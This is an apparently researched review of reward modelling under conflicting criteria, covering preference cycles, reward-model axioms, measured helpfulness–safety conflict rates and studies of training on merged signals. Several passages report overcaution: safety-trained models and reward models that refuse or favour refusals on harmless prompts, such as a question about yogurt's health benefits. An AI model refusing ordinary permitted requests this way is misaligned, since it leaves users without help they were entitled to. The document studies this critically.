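Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study cycles in the majority preferences of labellers who each rank responses consistently. They prove that, without ties, a scalar reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. In that case, each response's reward can be the number of other responses it beats by majority. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

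If three responses are ranked three times independently, with every order equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or one in 18. Liu and colleagues get a similar figure for large populations. They randomly drew the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

The chance of a cycle rises with the number of responses. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so three random orders of them produce 84/18, or about 4.7, cyclic triples on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For three labellers, this can be shown by dividing the responses into n/3 separate triples. Each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the others, so the probability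 that all of them do is (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 0.3% for 300 responses.

A more general version of the theorem allows some rankings to be more likely than others. In this version, each labeller builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. Better responses can have higher weights, as long as the ratio between the highest and lowest weights stays bounded as the number of responses grows.

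That bound is a strong assumption when the pool includes nonsense responses. "At least one cycle" is also a weak result, because under the random model 17 of every 18 triples have a consistent order, however many responses there are. The theorem is about human labellers, and applying it to three criteria assumes that the criteria rank responses independently, apart from the shared weights. Criteria that tend to agree produce fewer cycles.

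A cycle may not matter for choosing the best response. If a response E scored 7 on every criterion, it would beat A on factuality and safety, B and D on helpfulness and safety, and C on helpfulness and factuality. E would then win a majority against every other response and have the highest Borda total, even though A, B and C still form a cycle below it. Liu and colleagues call such a response a Condorcet winning response. Under their random model with three labellers, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves that chance.

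### Reward models with limited features

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give each response any number. Under that assumption, the model respects dominance, because if B is better than D on every criterion, B wins at least as often as D against any third response. Actual reward models compute the reward from features of the text, so they can violate dominance.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of numerical features, and assumes that each voter has one too. It tests whether rules for combining voters' preferences into a single linear reward meet two requirements. The first is Pareto optimality, the condition from Arrow's theorem. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with every majority, the rule selects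 that ranking. The paper proves that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both.

In a version of their counterexample, responses P, Q and R have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). One criterion, which supplies two thirds of the labels, is the sum of the features and gives the order P, Q, R. The other is minus the first feature and gives the reverse order. The best rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A linear reward produces these values with a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

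Now add R′, a near-copy of R with features (−0.01, 0.02). It dominates R, scoring 0.01 higher on both criteria, but its fitted reward is about 0.005 lower because the fit ignores the second feature. Adding near-copies of P and Q as well leaves the fit almost unchanged, so the best linear reward puts R′ below R even though R′ is preferred in every label comparing the two. The disputed pairs determine the fit because their responses have very different features, while R and R′ are too similar to affect it.

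Penalising the reward only for disagreeing with majorities ensures majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality. Their own rule satisfies both requirements. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. From these rankings, it chooses the first-place response that wins the most majorities, then fills second place the same way, and so on. The rule runs in polynomial time, but it is a theoretical proposal that they did not use to train a language model.

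Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the argument to criteria instead of people, treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They think Pareto optimality matters more here, because a handful of principles will often agree on which of two responses is better, while a large group of raters rarely will.

A more flexible reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both requirements, and that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters can still violate Pareto optimality. Their counterexamples grow with the model, from 8 responses for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible reward avoids the small counterexamples but fails on larger ones. They conjecture that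 the same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. A comparison corresponds to an arrow from one response's features to the other's. Suppose the arrows all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two principles differ. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward then respects dominance in every direction, including directions absent from a particular dataset. They show that if the reward opposed a direction that all the principles favour, turning it towards that direction would lower the loss for every principle. If the lengths vary with direction, the reward can violate Pareto optimality even when the arrows cover all directions equally (GPT-6 completed the proof of that counterexample).

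Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the comparisons or collect more to cover all directions evenly. Real feature spaces have thousands of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet know how many comparisons even coverage would require.

Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, though it may not be a desirable property. With two principles, it requires the reward to follow whichever one supplies more than half of the labels. If one principle's share rose from 49% to 51%, the model would switch from the other principle to that one, but most developers would want a gradual change.

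### Do richer representations expose more cycles?

A reward model does not see a response directly. The language model inside it turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding, and the last layer computes the reward from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss, the 0.057 in the three-way tie, into two parts:

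excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

Both parts use win rates averaged over responses that have the same embedding. The embedding loss is the KL divergence between the true and the averaged win rates, and the agreement cost is the KL divergence between the averaged win rates and the reward model's predictions. Both are averaged over pairs.

Suppose the embedding cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B 2/3 of the time and C beats B 1/3 of the time, so the merged response beats B half the time. Every averaged win rate is 50%, and giving all three responses the same score fits these rates perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057. If the embedding separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the win rates show the cycle and the agreement cost is 0.057.

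Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost, under a mild limit on how extreme the reward differences can be. A triple with cycle sum S contributes at least κS²/18, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its three pairs. The predicted log-odds must differ from the correct ones by S in total, and the agreement cost is lowest when this error is spread evenly, S/3 per pair. For A, B and C, κ is 2/9 and the bound is 0.053, just under the exact value. A similar decomposition holds for DPO.

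Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on simulated annotators and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. As the embedding gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They interpreted this as a trade-off between capturing too little and finding too many contradictions.

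The decomposition is correct, but cycles cannot explain the intermediate minimum when each finer embedding keeps all the information in the coarser one, as in the simulation. A reward model with the finer embedding can still compute every reward that the coarser one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. In the example, this loss stays at 0.057 and only moves from one part of the decomposition to the other. Incomplete fitting is a likely cause of the minimum. For reward models, the researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps. For DPO, they evaluated a fixed policy and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of merged responses, which need not give the best reward at any dimension.

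The three real datasets also record disagreement between people rather than between criteria. Nobody rated the sushi separately for taste and healthiness, so the rise in agreement cost shows only that no single score fits pooled human preferences perfectly. When the labels do mix criteria, cycles arise because labellers applied different criteria, and even a perfect embedding of the response does not record which criterion was applied. If the reward model also receives the criterion as input, it can learn a separate, cycle-free order for each one.

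## How often do the criteria disagree in real preference data?

The problems described so far arise only when the criteria disagree. To find out how often that happens, researchers need response pairs that someone has judged on each criterion separately.

### Datasets that label several criteria

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses to 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In HelpSteer, people rated responses to 10,459 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Neither dataset has a safety score. The closest scores to factuality are truthfulness in UltraFeedback and correctness in HelpSteer, though correctness also covers relevance.

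HelpSteer2, a successor, keeps the same five criteria. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), three to five people rated each of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators gave only one overall verdict per pair, from "slightly better" to "much better", so we can't calculate how often the criteria conflict from those verdicts.

Safety datasets usually cover helpfulness too, but not factuality, and most call safety "harmlessness". PKU-SafeRLHF and the related BeaverTails contain questions that invite harmful answers. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), more than 28 annotators labelled PKU-SafeRLHF with the help of AI tools. They judged the response, not the prompt, so refusing a harmful question counts as safe. They graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. A version with 30,000 pairs, used in *BSO* (2026), records which response is more helpful and whether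 each one is safe.

The safer response in a pair can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and 82.2% of the preferred responses were classified as unsafe.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset also labels helpfulness and safety, but in separate conversations. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in open-ended conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they were trying to provoke harmful responses. No pair of responses has both labels, so the labels alone can't show how often the two criteria conflict.

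The MultiPref dataset covers helpfulness, factuality and safety on the same pairs of responses. It has 10,461 pairs. Four people judged each pair, two of them crowdworkers and two with a graduate degree in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). They judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality independently (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025), and could call two responses equal. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) converts each judgement of helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness into one of five values from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the two responses are equal.

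MultiPref could therefore answer the question most directly. *Diverging Preferences* reports a 39% disagreement rate for it, but this is the share of pairs on which different people favoured different responses, not how often the criteria conflicted. The conflict rates below come from datasets that each lack at least one of the three criteria and use different prompts, so one cannot combine them into a figure for all three.

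### Measured conflict rates

Li and colleagues calculated conflict rates from the labels supplied with each dataset, as did Tsoi and Dönmez. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead generated new responses with a fine-tuned model and scored them with a separate reward model for each criterion. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, also used reward models but measured conflict only among pairs that their algorithm had selected for training.

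In all four studies, a pair conflicts if at least two criteria favour different responses. Tsoi and Dönmez always compare helpfulness with one other criterion, and they drop pairs that tie on either criterion. The conflict rates for Lee and colleagues are 100% minus the agreement they report, which is a valid conversion because reward-model scores almost never tie.

| Study | Data | Criteria | Judge | Conflict rate |
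|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Helpfulness, safety | Dataset's annotators | 53.8% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | Any two of three, four or five | People | 11.9%, 15.9%, 17.9% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness | People | 2.7% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | Helpfulness, coherence | People | 6.7% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | Helpfulness, complexity | People | 20.2% |
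| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | Helpfulness, verbosity | People | 22.6% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | HH-RLHF prompts | Helpfulness, safety | Reward models | 74.0% |
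| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails prompts | Helpfulness, safety | Reward models | 73.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit posts to summarise | Summary quality, faithfulness to the post | Reward models | 56.4% |
| Vu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, safety | Reward models | 50–60% |
| Vu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Any two of four | Reward models | 29–44% |
| Vu and colleagues | HelpSteer | Any two of five | Reward models | 58–80% |

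Li and colleagues call their first dataset BeaverTails, but their link leads to PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. In 53.8% of its pairs, the more helpful response is the less safe one, slightly above the 50% that two unrelated criteria would produce. Under the formula arccos(ρ)/π, this rate corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12 between helpfulness and safety.

The same formula fits the figures from Lee and colleagues well. On HH-RLHF prompts, they report a Spearman correlation of −0.652 between the helpfulness and safety scores. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, and for normally distributed scores one can convert it to the ordinary correlation ρ:

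ρ = 2 · sin(π · (−0.652) / 6) = −0.670.

The predicted conflict rate is arccos(−0.670)/π, or 73.4%, so the predicted agreement rate is 26.6%. The measured agreement rate is 26.0%. On BeaverTails prompts, the predicted rate is 26.4% and the measured rate is 26.1%. For the summaries, both are 43.6%.

The formula overestimates how often criteria conflict when ratings are whole numbers. Helpfulness and coherence scores in HelpSteer have a correlation of 0.635, as do helpfulness and honesty scores in UltraFeedback. The formula predicts a conflict rate of 28% for both, but Tsoi and Dönmez measured 6.7% in HelpSteer and 18.1% in UltraFeedback. Ties are a likely reason, because two responses of nearly equal quality often get the same whole number on at least one criterion, and such a pair doesn't count as a conflict. Finer ratings would probably turn many of these ties into conflicts.

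### Why the rates differ

The conflict rates of 2.7% for HelpSteer and 19.2% for UltraFeedback count only pairs with a winner on both criteria. These are 43% of the HelpSteer training pairs, where the criteria are helpfulness and correctness, and 48% of the UltraFeedback pairs, where they are helpfulness and truthfulness. As shares of all pairs, the conflict rates would be about 1% and 9%.

Ties may also explain an apparent contradiction in the table. Li and colleagues found a conflict rate of 17.9% for all five HelpSteer criteria, yet Tsoi and Dönmez found 22.6% for helpfulness and verbosity alone. If both had counted the same pairs in the same way, the rate for five criteria would be at least as high, because it would include every conflict between helpfulness and verbosity. If Li and colleagues kept tied pairs in the total, the comparable rate for helpfulness and verbosity is about 7%.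 Li and colleagues may also have left out long responses, as they did in their training experiments. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited texts to 512 tokens, their rate fell to 15.9%.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) shows that the rate of disagreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. In about 5,200 comparisons of answers to clinical questions, the preferred answer had a lower safety rating than the rejected one in only 4.0% of cases, but the two ratings were tied in another 42%. Counting ties as disagreements raises the rate to 46.0%, while excluding tied comparisons gives a rate of about 7%.

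That study compares safety with overall preference rather than helpfulness, but its low conflict rate also suggests that the choice of prompts affects how often criteria disagree. A dangerous answer to a clinical question is usually unhelpful to the patient who asked it, so safety and helpfulness tend to agree. PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, includes a question about how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. A full answer to that question is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. A dataset made up of such questions will have a high conflict rate even if the two criteria rarely conflict in everyday use.

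The reward model used to score responses can also create conflicts. Lee and colleagues found that models trained to score well on safety refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The safety reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a second safety model, not used in training, gave them low ones. The first model was trained on the part of HH-RLHF in which people tried to provoke harmful responses, so it may have had little chance to learn when a refusal is unnecessary. Some of the 74.0% conflict rate on HH-RLHF prompts may therefore come from a faulty measure of safety. This problem cannot explain the nearly identical rate on BeaverTails, where the questions are harmful and refusing is usually right.

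Lee and colleagues do not say whether the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If they do not, the reported rates also reflect differences between prompts, whereas preference training compares only responses to the same prompt.

How researchers select the pairs can also have a large effect. In HelpSteer, Vu and colleagues found conflicts in 58–80% of pairs, while Li and colleagues found them in 17.9% for the same five criteria. Vu and colleagues used an algorithm that selects labels likely to change the model's current preference. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance that helpfulness favours response A and a 10% chance that safety does. Whatever probability the model gives to A being better, it is at least 40 percentage points away from one of these predictions, so the algorithm counts the pair as informative. If all the criteria agree and the model already agrees with them, the pair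 adds no information. The algorithm therefore tends to pick conflicting pairs, even though it does not select for conflict directly. Reward models also give decimal scores, which turn small differences into conflicts that whole-number ratings would record as ties.

Even with the same prompts and judges, the rate of disagreement can change as the model writing the responses changes. *GD²PO* (2026) tracked conflicts between criteria during reinforcement learning. For some models, conflicts were common early in training and soon became rarer, but those between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout.

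### What UltraFeedback's single verdict reflects

UltraFeedback has no safety scores, yet developers use it to train general-purpose assistants. Many use a binarized version, which replaces the four scores with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested whether the chosen responses are also safer by rescoring 500 random pairs with reward models. Two general-purpose models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, scored the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, respectively. ArmoRM's separate safety score was higher for the chosen response in only 45.2% of pairs.

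ArmoRM's training data included UltraFeedback, which could have inflated its agreement with the labels. Skywork was not trained on UltraFeedback, and it agreed with the labels almost as often. Both models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, so even judges that rate overall quality disagree fairly often.

The paper interprets the 45.2% as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The result is only just statistically below 50% (p = 0.033). With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%. This is better evidence that the labels contain little information about safety than that they favour unsafe responses. Even this reading assumes that the safety scorer works on ordinary prompts. The scorer was trained on BeaverTails, and if its scores for other kinds of prompts were mostly noise, it would agree with the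 labels about half the time whatever the labels reflected.

People's choices may also depend less on safety than on other criteria. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated whole conversations on helpfulness, factuality and safety, among other qualities, and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. The two ratings were closely related for helpfulness and factuality, but much less for safety.

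### Predicting which criteria can improve together

Tsoi and Dönmez investigated whether a developer can tell before training if one model can improve on two criteria at once. They used the conflict rate and the correlation between scores on the two criteria. To calculate the correlation, they generated a response to each of 400 prompts with the reference model and scored it on both criteria with ArmoRM. They expected a low conflict rate and a high correlation to mean that both criteria could improve together.

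The test used models trained with MODPO, a version of DPO that combines helpfulness labels with a reward model for a second criterion. The weight w on helpfulness ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and each weight required a separate model. The starting models were Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and each trained model's ArmoRM scores were compared with those of the reference model.

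The predictions held for HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence rarely conflict with helpfulness (correlations of 0.98 and 0.91), and each improved together with it at every weight. At w = 0.1, for example, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Complexity had a conflict rate of 20.2% with helpfulness and a correlation of only 0.10. Complexity improved at every weight, but helpfulness clearly improved at only two of the five.

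Tsoi and Dönmez trained some models to write more and others to write less. The 22.6% conflict rate for verbosity in the table treats longer responses as better. Treating shorter ones as better reverses every verbosity label, so the rate becomes 77.4%. As expected from such a high rate, the models trained for brevity became either briefer or more helpful, but not both. At w = 0.1, responses averaged 41 words, compared with 202 for the reference model, and helpfulness fell to 0.573. At w = 0.8, helpfulness rose to 0.696, but the responses became more verbose than the reference model's.

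The predictions were wrong for UltraFeedback. Its correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88 and its conflict rates were below 20%, so helpfulness should have improved together with each of the other criteria. Instead, the criterion paired with helpfulness got worse at every weight. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507.

The models had learned to write long, repetitive text. One averaged 972 words per response, compared with 234 for the reference model. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore regenerated all the responses from the same models, penalising repetition and blocking any repeated sequence of four tokens. This roughly halved the responses' length. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, but the average UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both criteria. Honesty and instruction-following now improved together with helpfulness at every weight, as predicted.

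Truthfulness still did not improve. Its best score was 0.574, against 0.595 for the reference model, and it fell to 0.543 at the highest weight on helpfulness. Of the three UltraFeedback criteria compared with helpfulness, truthfulness also had the highest conflict rate and the lowest correlation. These measurements may therefore have ranked the criteria correctly, even though truthfulness did worse than they suggested.

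Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that length affects GPT-4's ratings more than the human ratings in HelpSteer, which scores verbosity separately. If GPT-4 rates longer responses higher on every criterion, its labels will agree across criteria partly because of length. The conflict rate will then look low, and training on the labels will produce longer responses that are not necessarily better.

The experiment does not prove that GPT-4's labels caused the failure, because the two datasets also differed in their prompts, criteria and starting models, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. Blocking repetition changes the content of a response as well as its length. ArmoRM scored both versions, so the higher scores could mean that the responses were better or just that ArmoRM penalizes repetition.

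In another experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez trained the instruction-following reward model either only on pairs where that criterion conflicted with helpfulness or only on pairs where it did not. The reference model scored 0.432 for helpfulness and 0.509 for instruction-following. At w = 0.2, training on the conflicting pairs gave 0.430 and 0.522, while training on the others gave 0.458 and 0.486. The conflicting pairs shifted the result towards instruction-following but did not produce a clear trade-off. The two sets also differed in size, which may have affected the result.

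These rates set a lower limit on a single ranking's errors, because a ranking without ties must contradict at least one criterion on every conflicting pair. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness conflict on only 2.7% of untied pairs, so one score can nearly suffice for both, and Tsoi and Dönmez argue that offering users a trade-off between them would be a false choice. Helpfulness and truthfulness conflict on about one in five untied pairs in UltraFeedback, and helpfulness and safety conflict on more than half in PKU-SafeRLHF. An assistant that seldom receives harmful requests could still have a low overall conflict rate, but its conflicts would be concentrated in the conversations where a wrong choice does the most harm.

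## What happens to models trained on the merged signal?

A model trained on a merged signal can do worse on a criterion because the criteria conflict or because the training method produced a worse model than it could have. If someone asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol, a response can help with the theft or be safe, and no training method changes that. But a model can refuse this request and still explain the health benefits of yogurt to the next user. If training on mixed labels produces a model that handles both requests badly, a better model was possible. Test scores average over many prompts, so they combine the two kinds of loss. One way to separate them is to look for another model that does at least as well on every criterion.

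### Reward models trained on two criteria

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF with the Bradley-Terry loss. They started from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each on the safety labels, the helpfulness labels and both together, using three random seeds for each version.

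One test has 284 harmful prompts, for which the reward model should favour a refusal. Another has 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, for which it should favour an answer. The table shows how often two of the models favoured the correct response.

| Training labels | GPT-2 large, refusal is right | GPT-2 large, answer is right | SmolLM2-1.7B, refusal is right | SmolLM2-1.7B, answer is right |
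|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 99.3% | 8.6% | 99.8% | 8.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 4.2% | 94.5% | 4.6% | 97.5% |
| Both | 79.0% | 57.4% | 93.9% | 64.6% |

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models do worse than each specialist on its own criterion. For GPT-2 large, the mixed model scores 20 points lower on refusals and 37 points lower on answers. But the specialists have learned little more than to favour refusals or to favour answers, whatever the prompt. Averaged over the two tests, the GPT-2 large specialists score 54% and 49%, close to chance, while the mixed model scores 68%.

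One scalar reward could get every case right, because no pair in HH-RLHF has labels for both criteria and the two tests use different prompts. The impossibility of a single ranking therefore does not explain the shortfall. The mixed models have trouble telling a harmful prompt from one that only sounds harmful, though larger models seem to have less trouble. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the two SmolLM2 specialists beat the mixed model by an average of 6.0 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. For GPT-2, however, the largest version has the widest gap, 5.9 points, although the accuracy of that mixed model also varied a lot between seeds.

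The safety specialists chose the better response in 64–74% of pairs on some adversarial tests, in which the worse response looks more impressive, compared with 21–41% for the helpfulness specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that safety training makes a reward model harder to deceive. However, the same safety specialists chose the better response in only 18% of the easiest ordinary comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. They may have done well on the adversarial tests because they usually favour the less impressive response.

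The models learned little about factuality from either kind of label. One test had them pick the accurate response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The safety specialists averaged 33%, the helpfulness specialists 28% and the mixed models 27%.

### Evidence from individual neurons

To find out how the two criteria interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the units inside a network that respond with varying strength to each input. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of its neurons that responded most strongly, on average, to the data for its criterion, and switched them off by setting their outputs to zero. The safety specialists lost an average of 12 points on safety tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness specialists lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on safety tests. In GPT-2 large, however, switching off the safety neurons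 changed almost nothing.

The neurons selected for the two criteria overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons selected for only one criterion lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons may have had a larger effect partly because there were more of them, since an overlap of 50% makes the shared group twice as large as either remaining group.

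In a final experiment, the researchers copied the outputs of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on safety tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, so the evidence of opposite effects there is weak.

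Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as two criteria competing for the same neurons. The safety result could be explained equally well if some neurons simply represent whether a refusal is appropriate, which a good reward model also needs to represent. Copying their outputs from a model that nearly always favours refusals would then have the opposite effect on accuracy from copying them from a model that nearly always favours answers. The experiment shows that the shared neurons matter for refusals, but not that sharing them causes the mixed model's errors.

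### More or fewer conflicting pairs

Li and colleagues studied response pairs labeled on two criteria, which were helpfulness and safety in the dataset they call BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer. They drew training sets of equal size in which the two criteria conflicted on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs.

They trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains one model per criterion and then averages the models' parameters using the trade-off weights. For both methods and both datasets, the Pareto front moved down as the share of conflicting pairs rose. The decline was larger for helpfulness and safety than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the trained models were hardly better than the starting model. LLaMA-2-7B showed the same decline when they trained it with DPO soups on helpfulness and safety.

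A drawback of fewer conflicts was a narrower range of trade-offs, so changing the weights made less difference to the model. Li and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs by conflict makes the data less varied.

DPO soups have a simpler explanation. When no pairs conflict, the labels for the two criteria are identical, so the method averages two models trained on the same data, and changing the averaging weights has little or no effect. When 90% of pairs conflict, the two models learn from nearly opposite labels and move away from the reference model in nearly opposite directions. Averaging them equally then cancels most of what each has learned.

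Merging causes that cancellation, but not necessarily the whole decline. When the criteria agree on a pair, the preferred response shows the model how to improve on both, whereas a conflicting pair only shows how to gain on one by losing on the other. The set with 90% conflicts therefore has a tenth as many examples of joint improvement as the set with none, so any training method would have fewer to learn from.

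Despite the damage conflicting pairs can do, Vu and colleagues found that excluding them lowered average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Their algorithm requests labels one at a time, each for one pair on one criterion, and selects those predicted to change the model most. It collected 300 labels in each of six rounds. A second version excluded conflicting pairs and collected the same number of labels from the others. The largest drops in reward were on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and those on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were small. The reward models that scored the results had also supplied the training labels, so the experiment does not show that people would notice the difference.

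Both findings can hold because the two experiments used conflicting pairs differently. Li and colleagues always used both labels, while Vu and colleagues could collect just one. If the model already prefers the more helpful but less safe of two responses, the algorithm may collect only the safety label, so the pair corrects the model without sending contradictory training signals. When the algorithm collects both labels, training computes a separate gradient for each criterion and combines them with a method designed for conflicting objectives, instead of adding them.

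The remaining pairs also differed in how useful they were for training in the two studies. Li and colleagues took their pairs from a fixed dataset, and an untrained model still had much to learn from responses that were better on both criteria. Vu and colleagues generated new responses in every round, and by banning conflicting pairs they excluded many of the cases the model still got wrong.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differed in their models, criteria and measures of success. A direct test would keep the selection of pairs fixed and change only how training combines the criteria.

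### Training on safety and helpfulness together or in turn

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that the prompts limit how safe and helpful a model can become. They took safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2, and had a Llama 3 model write 16, 32 or 64 responses to each. For each prompt, they used the highest-reward safe response as the preferred one and the lowest-reward unsafe response as the rejected one. If all the responses were safe, they used the worst of them as the rejected one. They then trained the model with DPO, either on one criterion after the other or on both together.

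| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| In turn, 16 responses per prompt | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| In turn, 32 responses | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| In turn, 64 responses | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Together, 16 responses | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Together, 32 responses | 99.6% | 53.0% |
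| Together, 64 responses | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training on helpfulness and safety in separate stages made the model very safe but less helpful than it was at the start, with win rates below 50%. Training on both together gave win rates 8 to 19 points higher, and at least 99.4% of responses were harmless. The loss of helpfulness therefore came from training in stages, not from making the model safe.

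Huang and colleagues also regard the 53–54% as a ceiling, because sampling more responses did not raise it. They attribute this limit to prompts that each serve a single purpose. On the safety prompts, over 30% of the model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and a short refusal was enough to beat an unsafe response. A low helpfulness score for refusing a harmful request is not a fault in itself, but training does damage when the model also learns to give poor answers to ordinary requests.

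But the ceiling depends on the data and the method. When Huang and colleagues took the helpfulness data from UltraFeedback instead, the existing method MO-ODPO reached 95.0% harmless responses and a 69.1% win rate. Their own method, which rewrites prompts to combine several purposes, reached 96.5% harmless responses and a 79.1% win rate.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied sequential training of agents, which are models that act by using tools. The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools, and other models score each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked for the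 dose afterwards.

Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, on safety, on helpfulness, or on both in either order. To measure how much of the safety training survived later helpfulness training, he calculated

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A value of 0 means the second stage undid the first completely, and a value of 1 means it did no harm. The average was 0.84, with individual results between 0.64 and 1.05. In the opposite order, helpfulness gains almost disappeared. Their persistence averaged 0.11 or 0.04, depending on β, and neither figure differs clearly from zero.

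This contrasts with earlier work on chat models, where a little further training often undid safety training. Plaut presents his result as one about a different setting, where safety mostly means acting carefully on a legitimate request rather than refusing a harmful one. He also grants that his helpfulness training may have been weak. The models had little room to improve in helpfulness, since they began with scores of 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for safety.

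Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on both criteria together still produced a result on this line, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both, such as looking up the missing information before acting.

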